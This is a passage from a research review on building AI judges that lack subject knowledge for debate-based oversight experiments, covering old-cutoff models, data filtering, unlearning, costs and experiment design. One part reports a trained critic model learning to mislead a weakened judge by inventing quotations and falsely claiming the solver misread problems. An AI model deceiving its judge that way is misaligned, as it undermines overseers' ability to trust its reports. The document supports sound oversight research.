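Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of talkie's text comes from scans. The software that transcribes them often makes mistakes, such as "Cit4" for "City" in a copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on such text was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Newer transcription models make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text.

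To separate the effect of the old text from that of model size, Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of talkie on recent web pages, using the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on average, especially on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 cut the gap roughly in half. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

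Post-training was difficult because ordinary example conversations are full of modern facts and habits. Levine and colleagues began with exchanges based on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the answers it rated higher. This raised talkie's average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes talkie behave in modern ways, and the smaller version started answering in bulleted lists.

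Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this in TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cutoff. Every word of an answer in its post-training data had to come from a historical document, apart from common function words such as "the". Modern models helped write and select the examples, but they could not add new technical terms to the answers. TypewriterLM follows instructions about as well as GPT-1900, a historical model whose developer used freely written modern answers.

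In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, at about the level of GPT-3, that summer. They estimated that over a trillion tokens of historical text might be available, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest models of this kind.

### Yearly models for finance and history

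Finance researchers have a similar problem to oversight researchers. When they test a trading strategy on old news, the model's training data may already show which companies did well. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a series of models with successive cutoffs. A follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), added post-training with the same cutoffs. One of its models was trained only on text available up to 1999.

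Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens of web pages, which they selected by the date a crawler copied them. A page may be much older than its copy date but can't be newer, so selecting pages this way can make a model's knowledge older without letting in later facts.

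Library catalogues can make the more harmful error of dating a text too early. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to journals or book series that had started before 1913. The catalogue gave the year of the first volume, so their filter also let in volumes published decades later.

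Yan and colleagues checked their models' cutoffs by measuring how well each model predicted text from different years, and found that the trend reversed at the model's cutoff. Luo and colleagues warn that such averages can't rule out individual leaks, so they also asked about particular events. The same caution applies to Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

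The DatedGPT models also provide evidence that later knowledge affects a judgement even when nobody asks for that knowledge. Yan and colleagues had models rate 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. They compared ratings from models whose training data ended before the headline's year with ratings from the 2024 model. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher for the earlier models and 0.330 points higher for the 2024 model. The 2024 model may be slightly better in general, but the researchers think better data is unlikely to explain the difference.

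A series of models with yearly training cutoffs could provide matched judges for a debate. For a question about a 2020 event, the 2017 model would be the uninformed judge and the 2024 model the informed one. Their average scores on general tests are close, at 40.1% and 41.8%. However, the experimenter would have to check that the 2024 model had learned about the event, and neither model is likely to judge a debate well.

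### Old subjects, expiring questions and weak judges

The main limit of this method is that a recent cutoff removes only recent facts. This suits an experiment about new research or current events, but it doesn't produce a judge like the person in the warfarin example, who knows nothing about the whole field.

A much earlier cutoff removes modern medicine, but in a debate about warfarin, talkie would resemble a well-read person from 1930 more than a present-day layperson. Textbooks from 1930 are probably well represented in its training data, so it may have detailed medical knowledge that later research has overturned. It also lacks much of what any adult now knows about antibiotics, vaccines and ordinary painkillers.

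Questions written for an existing model also stop working for newer models. A set about events between October 2025 and September 2026 could work for Haiku 4.5, but Haiku 5.5 came out in October 2026, and its training data may cover many of those events. Later models may even have trained on the published questions and debates.

Replacing the questions takes time, because measuring blind accuracy to within 3 points requires about 1,070 two-choice questions. FinCutBench adds 200 questions a month, so collecting that many would take a little over five months. But half of its questions concern market prices, which give debaters little to argue about. The 70 a month that come from research reports are more suitable, but collecting enough of them would take about 15 months. LLMLagBench averages about seven questions a week, so it would take almost three years, although its developers could presumably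 select more.

The experimenter can avoid this by keeping the same judge. An open-weight model remains available after its developer has replaced it, and every month there are more facts newer than its training data. But the judge also falls further behind current models in reading and reasoning, so a poor result may be due more to the outdated judge than to debate.

Models trained specifically to have an early cutoff are even weaker. The table gives their scores on two sets of school science questions and a test of everyday situations, where guessing scores about 25%. The DatedGPT scores come from Yan and colleagues, and the rest come from Luo and colleagues. Both groups tested GPT-2 XL, and their scores for it differ by at most two points.

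| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easy science | Harder science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| DatedGPT, 2024 version | 2024 | 1.3 billion | 49.6% | 34.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

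The historical models' low scores come partly from unfamiliar language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the everyday situations in 1800s style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. But style doesn't explain everything. Qwen3-4B was still well ahead, and *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that even fill-in questions seemed too complex for the post-trained talkie.

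For a debate experiment, it is therefore better to use a recent model and questions about events after its release. The debate studies by Khan et al., Kenton et al. and Carro et al. did not use such questions. Carro et al. compared human judges with model judges. Repeating that comparison with developments first reported after the model judges' release would remove much of the models' advantage in prior knowledge. It would also require new human judges, because people may have read about the same developments in the news.

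## Whether an ignorant judge can still follow the argument

Asking a judge about events after its knowledge cutoff does not affect its ability to read. Unlearning, filtering and gradient routing change what the model has learned, and removing medical facts this way may also remove the ability to read about medicine.

A person who has never studied medicine can still follow much of the warfarin debate. Suppose one side says in its first turn that ibuprofen has no effect on clotting, and in its last turn that the effect wears off within a day. A careful reader will notice that this side has now conceded there is an effect. The same reader can learn what platelets do from an explanation and remember it two turns later. A model judge has to do both with medical text specifically, so a good score on general reading tests isn't enough.

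### Answering from a passage

O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest form of this ability with their 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models were trained on very little of this biology, but they did well when the prompt included the abstract, as the unfiltered model did. After the researchers added circuit breaking, the filtered models did poorly even when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer.

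The filtered models had few relevant facts left to lose, so circuit breaking must mainly have damaged their ability to use the passage. O'Brien and colleagues welcomed this because they wanted models that would not help someone who pastes a dangerous paper into the prompt. But an experimenter who needs a judge wants a model that can still use information in the prompt.

Circuit breaking and RMU both disrupt activations according to the topic of the text, whether the information comes from the weights or from the prompt, so suppressing knowledge of warfarin would disrupt an entire debate about it. If "warfarin slows clotting" and "warfarin speeds up clotting" produce nearly the same activations, the later layers are unlikely to detect that the claims conflict. All the safeguards failed when O'Brien and colleagues combined the abstract with fine-tuning, so the damage is reversible, but fine-tuning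 can also restore the knowledge that circuit breaking suppressed.

The good result for filtering comes from questions that Claude had made easy for anyone with the abstract. The model may often have been able to answer them by matching a phrase in the question to one in the abstract. A debate gives the judge two accounts that can't both be right, and a judge that only matches phrases will find support for each.

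A harder version would give the judge two passages, one arguing for each answer. The passage for the wrong answer would contain a flaw that a careful reader could find, such as a conclusion that contradicts the passage's own figures. Laypeople would take the same test. If they picked the sound passage 80% of the time and the judge only 55%, the judge would have lost more than the knowledge that laypeople lack.

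### Medical words without their meanings

Rathi and Radford give more reason to worry that a judge trained on filtered data may not follow the argument, especially if the filtering was by token. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on example conversations and then asked them common health questions from HealthSearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the token-filtered models' answers three to four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and 10 to 20 times less correct (the paper gives slightly different figures in two places). Document filtering did less harm. All the models handled ordinary, non-medical instructions about equally well.

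The unfiltered model correctly answered that adults usually get botulism from contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong bacteria. A model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C, and the document-filtered model made a similar mistake.

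An ignorant judge should get medical questions wrong, but a layperson would not make these mistakes. Someone who has never heard of botulism still knows that a cold is an illness. A judge that takes "cold" to mean low temperature will misread a sentence even if it understands the rest of it. Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models would repeat medical words from the prompt but almost always used them incorrectly.

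However, these prompts contained only a question. A model that cannot define a thrombus may follow an argument about one after a debater explains that it is a blood clot. The models were also very small, and a larger one might more easily learn a new word's meaning from the transcript.

The probe results raise a related problem, because token-filtered models recognised medical text but separated its subfields poorly, and worse than document-filtered models did. Rathi and Radford suggest a token-filtered model mainly distinguishes material it has trained on from material it hasn't.

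That distinction can be useful, because a judge should indicate when it has no basis for a verdict. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions, the token-removal model declined about twice as many as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. An experimenter could similarly train a judge to give each answer a probability of 50% when it has no basis for choosing between them. The judge might instead learn to give 50% whenever a debate is about medicine, however good the arguments are.

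Poor separation within medicine could do more harm. The warfarin dispute depends on the difference between slowing clotting and irritating the stomach lining. If the judge represents both as unfamiliar medical text, it may not detect that a reply about the stomach leaves the point about clotting unanswered. It is uncertain whether this would happen in a real debate, because the probes used models with only 61 million parameters and medical research papers, whereas debaters can write for a lay reader.

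The experimenter can help the judge follow the argument by requiring debaters to explain technical terms, or by giving the judge a neutral glossary. But a glossary can give away answers. For example, an entry that defines an anticoagulant as a drug that makes bleeding more likely supplies part of the argument. The experimenter should therefore measure the judge's blind accuracy with the glossary in the prompt.

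Letting the judge ask questions may help too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes two groups' experiments in which human judges answered questions about stories. Debate didn't help in the first group's experiments, where judges could briefly read part of the story, but it did in the second group's, where judges couldn't read any of it. The second group attributed the difference partly to longer debates and to letting judges question the debaters.

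### Checking a claim without knowing the subject

A judge can understand every sentence of a debate and still just believe the more confident side. In the code and logic experiments of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helped only when the critic was both better than the unaided judge at recognising right answers and had its claims checked by the judge.

The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict and recorded how often it had worked something out for itself. In the table, "gain" is the improvement over consultancy, in points on the study's balanced score.

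| Debater and judge | Task | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

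Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, yet it checked the claims it read and benefited greatly from debate. The smaller gpt-oss model could solve most of its problems but usually summarised the critic without checking. A judge therefore doesn't need to be capable of finding an answer to judge an argument about it. The evidence is limited to five pairings on two quite different tasks. The Qwen gain also fell from 14 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt.

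In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case in which checking worked. A program had to build a tree of *n* connected points such that the sizes of all its branches, counting the whole tree as one, added up to a given total *s*. The program rejected *s* as impossible only if it was less than *n*. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other point hangs directly from the root. With three points, the whole tree has size 3 and the two single points have size 1 each, so the smallest total is 5, but the program would have accepted 3.

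Without the critic, the judge tested the program on the supplied examples and approved it. With the critic, it needed to check only one small claim. It worked through the case of three points and rejected the program.

In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result for *n* = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks using a special rule for zero that wasn't in the program, then confidently dismissed the objection. Elasky and colleagues report that the least capable judges checked least often and made more errors when they did.

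Removing a judge's medical knowledge makes the first condition easy to meet, because almost any informed debater will recognise right answers better than a judge who guesses. But it makes the second condition harder to meet. In the code and logic tasks, the judge had the whole problem in its prompt and could check the critic's claims by counting or tracing a program. A judge without medical knowledge cannot use these methods to check whether ibuprofen affects platelets.

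A judge that lacks the knowledge under test can still check whether a debater contradicts an earlier statement, misquotes the opponent or ignores an objection. It can also catch arithmetic errors, such as a debater calling a rise from 2 to 4 bleeds per 100 patients a 50% increase. It can give some weight to claims that both sides accept, since each side has a reason to dispute a false claim that hurts its case. But if the two sides disagree about what a drug does or whether a trial took place, the judge has only their assertions to go on unless one of them can connect the claim to something it can check.

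In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and another to criticise the solutions. They rewarded both according to the verdicts of a smaller Gemini model. In one experiment, they weakened this judge so that it checked very little, by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words.

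With no critic, the weakened judge mostly repeated the solver's reasoning. Adding a critic made the judge easy to sway, and the critic learned to mislead it, often by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, the judge returned to the mathematical details, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched that of a solver trained with the stronger judge and a single critique.

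An ignorant judge has the opposite weakness, since it should keep its ability to reason and lack only the facts. It could detect an invented quotation by rereading the transcript if the experimenter gives it room to reason. Debaters' replies may also help such a judge more than they did in the code and logic experiments, where removing the later turns made no measurable difference. Those debaters had not trained to win against the judge, and the judge could check their first statements against the problem itself.

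### Turning a base model into a judge

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released are base models, trained to continue text but given no general training in following instructions. To serve as a judge, such a model needs training in answering questions and probably in weighing two sides of an argument. Each stage of this training can reintroduce knowledge of the target domain.

Rathi and Radford trained their models on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions, which raised accuracy on similar questions from 23% to 66%. Nearly three quarters of the questions came from school reading-comprehension tests, in which the answer depends on a passage. This training suits a judge well because it rewards reading the prompt. To train the models to answer in their own words, they used 460,000 example conversations. A larger set of 1.1 million made the answers less coherent.

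The description of this training doesn't mention removing medical material from either set. If one conversation in fifty concerned health, for example, the models would have been trained on 9,200 such conversations. The filtered models evidently learned little medicine from this training, since they still scored near chance on medical exams and answered health questions badly. A larger model might learn more from the same conversations.

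Training the judge on debates could leak knowledge more directly. If a training debate asks whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen, the correct verdict is itself a medical fact, and the transcript gives the reason for it. The training debates should therefore be about subjects other than the one being tested.

Debates about hidden stories are good training material for a judge because it can't get the right verdict from its weights. Training on them rewards the judge for using the transcript and teaches it almost no medicine. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* included a similar plan to train a judge and debaters in parallel on questions about hidden passages. But a judge trained this way may learn to pick the side with the better quotation, which is less useful in a medical debate without quotations.

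The experimenter also has to choose whether to train the judge on human verdicts or on the correct answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* proposes using the decisions of skilled human judges who are not experts in the subject and have been trained to state their confidence accurately. A model trained on these decisions would learn to judge more like people and make some of the same mistakes. Training on the correct answers would probably make it more accurate, partly because it might learn to spot signs of a false argument that people miss. That would be useful if the judge is meant to oversee real systems, but it would make the judge a worse predictor of how well people would do.

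Practice debates can bring back an unlearned model's suppressed knowledge even when they are on unrelated topics, and a historical model such as talkie can pick up modern ideas in post-training. The experimenter should therefore repeat the closed-book test after the last stage of training, and the open-book test too, because the model's reading ability can also change.

### No direct trial so far

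No published debate experiment appears to have used a judge whose knowledge of the subject researchers had unlearned or filtered out. Carro and colleagues came close when they steered the activations of three small open models towards a true or false belief, but this gave the judges an opinion instead of removing their knowledge. Debate didn't significantly improve any judge's accuracy, and the average loss was 8 to 11 points with every method of inducing the belief.

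The closest substitute is an experiment with invented worlds in the post *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their governments, histories and unsolved problems. It also wrote 106 questions that required combining several facts, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and the judge saw only the transcript.

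In some versions, the judge could also fact-check particular statements by asking another model whether the description supported them. The table shows how often the dishonest side won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 fact-checks, which comes from 39.

| Judge | No fact-checks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
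| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Without fact-checks, the larger judge chose the right side in 98% of debates about places it could not have known about, and the smaller judge in 81%. Ignorance of the facts was therefore much less of an obstacle than weak reading or reasoning.

A few fact-checks made the results worse, although some of the smaller judge's changes could be due to chance. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors arose because the fact-checker rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest side. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said that it had paid but didn't mention a dispute, and the fact-checker answered "no". About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors arose because it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and took this as a reason to believe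 that side's conclusion.

The 98% may overstate how well the judge followed the arguments, because a judge could do well by choosing the more specific answer. In the post's example question, the correct answer includes exact details, such as a 60% loss of toll revenue, while the wrong answer is vaguer. The post doesn't report the judge's accuracy when it sees the two answers without the debate, which would show how much this helped.

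The invented worlds also removed less knowledge than filtering out medicine would. The judge had never heard of these states, but it knew what blockades, tolls and iron are. It was in a similar position to a judge asked about a new drug trial. A judge trained without medical text, by contrast, might not know the ordinary words the debaters use to explain themselves.

An experimenter could run a first direct trial by training both of the paired models from O'Brien and colleagues as judges on the same hidden-story debates. The results on those debates would show whether either model can judge at all. The test debates about virology should include some about invented viruses, where neither judge can know the answer. If the filtered judge did much worse on those than the unfiltered one, it would have lost background knowledge or reading ability that the debates depend on. Laypeople should judge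 the same debates, because the filtered model is a good substitute for them only if it can follow roughly the same arguments.

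## What each method costs and when to use it

O'Brien and colleagues have already trained the two models for that trial, so running it would cost little. For most other subjects, the experimenter has to make the judge, and the computing can cost from a few dollars to more than a million.

### Training a judge from scratch

A standard rule estimates the computing that pretraining takes:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

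Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues did, therefore takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Training Talkie, the 13-billion-parameter model that Levine and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens, takes about 2.0 × 10²².

O'Brien and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10²² operations, more than the simple rule gives, mainly because their software repeated parts of the forward pass to save memory. One run took 15,632 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about five days on 128 of them. By the simple rule, each chip did about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 41% of its theoretical peak. The estimates below assume the same rate.

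*B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the H100's rental price at $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026. At that price, the run costs about $46,000. Six weeks earlier, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At those prices, the run would cost $43,000 to $55,000. The newer B200 chip cost $9.52 an hour in November, so it would save money only if it trained more than 3.2 times as fast as the H100.

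| Model | Operations | H100-hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, one year (1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens) | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | 540 | $1,600 |
| TypewriterLM (7.2 billion, 50 billion) | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1,500 | $4,400 |
| Largest GRAM model (5 billion, about 100 billion) | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | $6,100 |
| Talkie (13 billion, 260 billion) | 2.0 × 10²² | 14,000 | $41,000 |
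| O'Brien and colleagues (6.9 billion, 550 billion) | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,600 | $46,000 |
| Hypothetical judge (8 billion, 15 trillion) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 497,000 | $1.5 million |

The token count for GRAM assumes 20 tokens per parameter, as in its 800-million-parameter version. The TypewriterLM figure is a minimum because Luo and colleagues used more than 50 billion tokens.

These prices cover one successful run. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000. The models they released were trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens in total, which would cost about $200,000 at the November price. Rental prices may have been higher when they signed, and some of the money probably paid for trial runs. An experimenter should probably budget at least twice the price of the final run.

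The table includes the last row because the cheaper models understand text poorly. Even O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored far lower on MMLU than Qwen3.5 did with its biology experts removed. Closing that gap by training a model from scratch would take far more text, and even $1.5 million would pay for only a small model by current standards.

Filtering the data adds little computation. O'Brien and colleagues put their most expensive filter at 0.83% of the operations in a training run, and half of that went on generating synthetic text, mainly to train the classifier. But the filter ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s. Those 2,880 chip-hours were 18% of the time training took and would cost about $8,500 to rent. The chips were evidently working well below capacity, so a better-organised filter could be much cheaper.

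### Changing a finished model

Unlearning costs far less. By the same rule, training an eight-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of medical text and 10 million tokens of other text takes about 40 minutes on one H100 and costs $2. Trying a hundred combinations of settings would cost about $200. To test their models, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing subject by fine-tuning, and their longest run, on 305 million tokens, would cost about $26. Most of the expense is the researchers' time, because they have to check each candidate model for residual knowledge and for damage to its reading ability.

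Distilling the unlearned model into damaged weights costs far more. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO takes 60–80% of the compute of retraining, but this counts only training steps, and each step also runs the teacher. That extra forward pass adds about a third to the operations, bringing the total to roughly 80–107% of retraining, which would cost $37,000 to $49,000 for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The method therefore saves mainly on labels. Lee and colleagues also point out that a developer who already plans to distil a model can add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost.

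GRAM saves money when an experiment needs several judges. Roland and colleagues replaced five filtered runs with one. At the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models, that would cost $46,000 instead of $231,000, although nobody has tested GRAM above five billion parameters. An experimenter who needs only one ignorant judge and one informed judge saves a single run. In small models trained on children's stories, Roland and colleagues also increased the number of removable topics from four to 20. The model remained good at the topics it kept, and its performance on removed topics rose only modestly. Its compute ratio on general stories stayed at about 0.88, so the flexibility reduces compute efficiency.

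### Labels, questions and people

Expert work can cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP questions and document collections cost over $200,000 to create, more than four times the price of one of their runs. They could reuse this material to build and test their filter. A medical project could avoid much of this expense because medicine has public examination questions and a large, easily identified literature. A project on a company's internal procedures might have neither.

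An experimenter who uses questions about recent events has to write new ones whenever they replace the judge. LLMLagBench kept about a fifth of the candidate questions it checked, and at that rate a set of 1,070 would need about 5,250 candidates. If a checker spends one minute on each candidate, then ten minutes on each accepted question to write a plausible wrong answer and find documents for the debaters, the set costs about $13,000 at $50 an hour. Medical questions cost money to write too, but an experimenter whose judge lacks medical knowledge can reuse them for as long as they keep that judge.

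Researchers can instead recruit people as judges. If a layperson earns $20 an hour and takes 15 minutes to read a debate, each verdict costs $5. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter judge on filtered data costs about $55,000, including the filtering, which would pay for 11,000 human verdicts. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 verdicts and Carro and colleagues collected 507, so neither study would have saved money by training such a judge.

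At larger scale, however, a million verdicts from the 6.9-billion-parameter model cost about $56 in computing, while a million from humans would cost $5 million. The model's figure assumes that transcripts average 2,000 tokens and that the judge answers without written reasoning. A purpose-built judge is therefore worth its price mainly when many experiments share it or when its verdicts serve as the reward for training debaters.

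### The methods side by side

The costs in this table are for a judge of about seven billion parameters unless the table lists another model. They don't include training the model to judge.

| Method | Completeness of ignorance | Ability to read the domain | Domains covered | Cost | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Low; further training often restores the knowledge | Often damaged | Any with enough example text | About $2 an attempt, plus testing | Repeat the tests after any further training |
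| Unlearning, then distillation | Close to filtering in small models | Limited by the teacher | Same as unlearning | $37,000–49,000 | Any question in the domain |
| Document filtering | High, with stray passages left in | Good with a passage; untested in debate | Subjects a classifier can recognise | $55,000 | Any question in the domain |
| Token filtering | Higher on most measures | Doubtful; small models misused medical words | Same, but needs labels for tokens | At least $46,000, plus the filter | Any question in the domain |
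| Gradient routing (GRAM) | Close to filtering, and better when labels are missing | Untested | Several, chosen before pretraining | $46,000, plus labels | One model provides both judges |
| Questions newer than an existing model | Nearly complete if the facts postdate its release | Unchanged | New facts only | $13,000 per set of questions | New questions for each new judge |
| Model with an early cutoff | High, with some leaks | Weak in general | Everything after the cutoff | Free if released; $41,000 to train talkie | Many years of questions |

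### Two judges that differ only in what they know

The best experiment would use two judges, one ignorant and one informed, that are otherwise identical. The experimenter generates each debate once, saves it and gives both judges the same transcript. The two judges also need the same judge training, on debates outside the target domain. Each judge then answers every question under several conditions, starting afresh each time. These are invented results for two-choice questions:

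| What the judge reads with the question | Ignorant judge | Informed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind) | 51% | 85% |
| The debate's words in random order | 52% | 86% |
| A consultancy transcript | 55% | 81% |
| A debate transcript | 74% | 88% |
| A neutral passage containing the answer (open-book) | 93% | 95% |

The blind scores differ by 34 points. After correcting for guessing, the informed judge can answer about 70% of the questions and the ignorant judge about 2%, so the removal worked, at least as measured by direct questions.

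The main result is that debate raises the ignorant judge's accuracy by 23 points, which estimates how much debate helps a judge who doesn't know the subject. The same transcripts raise the informed judge's accuracy by only 3 points. The 20-point difference shows how much the informed judge's knowledge would have distorted the experiment. With 1,070 questions, the margin of error on that difference would be about 5 points if the four scores were independent, and it is usually smaller because both judges answer the same questions.

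Jumbling the words tests whether medical vocabulary alone brings back residual knowledge. A gain of 1 point is no sign that it does. A large gain would be harder to interpret, because the right answer's words may appear more often in the transcript.

Debate beats consultancy by 19 points for the ignorant judge and 7 for the informed one. These gaps measure the benefit of adding an opponent if the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

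In the open-book condition, the judges are only 2 points apart, so removing the knowledge has done little harm to simple reading. If the ignorant judge had scored 70% there, its poor reading could explain a disappointing debate result. It scores 19 points lower with debate than with the open book, which is how far debate falls short of giving the judge the answer in a reliable passage. Both judges should also read some debates on unrelated subjects, where their scores ought to match.

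The models that O'Brien and colleagues released suit this design. According to the scores on their model page, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the closest match is between two versions saved before the final phase of pretraining. The unfiltered version averages 60.2% on general tests and the strongly filtered one 60.0%, but their completion scores in the target domain are 36.1% and 25.7%. Both would need post-training first. The final versions may be easier to post-train because they have at least trained on instruction-like text.

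Levine and colleagues have released a modern twin of talkie for controlled comparisons (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*). The two models' training data differ in everything written since 1930, including how people write, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one subject. The twin is also a base model, so the experimenter would have to give it the same post-training as talkie.

With unlearning, the informed judge is the model before unlearning. The open-book control matters most for this method, because unlearning may have damaged the other judge's reading comprehension.

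Saved transcripts keep the comparison fair, but they don't show how debaters would adapt to the judge. In a second experiment, the researchers could train one pair of debaters against each judge and let both judges read all the debates. If debaters trained against the ignorant judge began to win with false claims that the informed judge rejected, they would have learned to exploit the judge's ignorance.

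### Choosing a judge for medical questions

Recruiting laypeople is the sensible choice for an experiment on the warfarin question and a thousand others like it. They cost less than a new model and are the people the judge is supposed to represent. The experimenter still has to measure their blind accuracy, because some of them will know about blood thinners.

If the experiment needs hundreds of thousands of verdicts, a cheap first step is to change the subject from medicine to virology and use the released pair of models. This would test the design before anyone pays for a medical judge. If the released models judge badly even on familiar subjects, filtering medicine out of another model of that size would waste money.

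The next step is to take a capable open-weight model and move its medical knowledge into removable experts, as Jin and colleagues did with biology using REX. The experimenter should train the model to judge before removing the experts, then compare the resulting model with a few hundred laypeople on the blind and open-book tests. If it matched them on both, it would be a usable substitute. If it fails the open-book test, a lower closed-book score won't make it usable.

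Pretraining a medical judge makes sense mainly for a developer who already plans to pretrain a model. Document filtering is safer than token filtering because the document-filtered models were better at using medical words. GRAM is more attractive when many medical pages lack labels, or when the developer wants both judges from one run. The developer should train a small version first, whichever method they choose. An 800-million-parameter GRAM model costs about $160 to train and is enough to test whether the labels work, but not whether the judge can follow a debate.

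### Choosing a judge for recent news

For recent news, the obvious choice is the most capable existing model whose release date leaves enough later events to ask about. In December 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 leaves only about two months of events, while Haiku 4.5 leaves more than a year. FinCutBench would provide roughly 770 research-report questions for Haiku 4.5 from November 2025 to September 2026. Converted to two-choice questions, these would give a margin of error of 3.5 points.

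An informed twin also takes little compute to make if the judge's weights are open. The experimenter fine-tunes a copy of the judge, but not the original, on reports of the events. Both need the same judge training, and the copy has to pass a closed-book test on the events. Fine-tuning can change more than knowledge, so the experimenter could give the original the same amount of fine-tuning on older news. If the weights are closed, the open-book condition has to substitute for the informed twin.

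The models with yearly cutoffs are more suitable for experiments that need events from several years, for instance to compare elections with different outcomes. The weights of the models in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* are open and fixed, so another team can repeat the experiment with the same judge. Yan and colleagues also mention PIT, a similar series with four billion parameters, about three times the size of their own models. A larger judge may follow debates better, but the experimenter should still test it on a few dozen easy debates first.

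### Choosing a judge for one small set of facts

When an experiment concerns only a few dozen facts, such as the side effects of one drug, filtering an entire pretraining corpus to remove them would be far too expensive, and the model might still infer them from what it knows about similar drugs. Unlearning is affordable, but Deeb and Roger retrained models after unlearning and recovered most of the targeted facts that the models had learned in pretraining.

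Using facts that no model has learned is easier. The experimenter can invent a drug, write its trial results and side effects, and give them to the debaters. Any strong model can then be the ignorant judge, with its reading ability and general medical knowledge intact. To make the informed judge, the experimenter fine-tunes a copy on thousands of documents about the invented drug, much as Slocum and colleagues did with false claims. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 million tokens would cost about $17, plus the cost of generating the documents.

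The judge must not be able to infer the invented facts from real pharmacology. If the invented drug slows clotting, the judge will guess that it causes bleeding, so it is better to ask which of two equally plausible side effects appeared in the trial. Giving a real drug a false name is riskier, because a debater who mentions that the substance is also a rat poison reveals that it may be warfarin.

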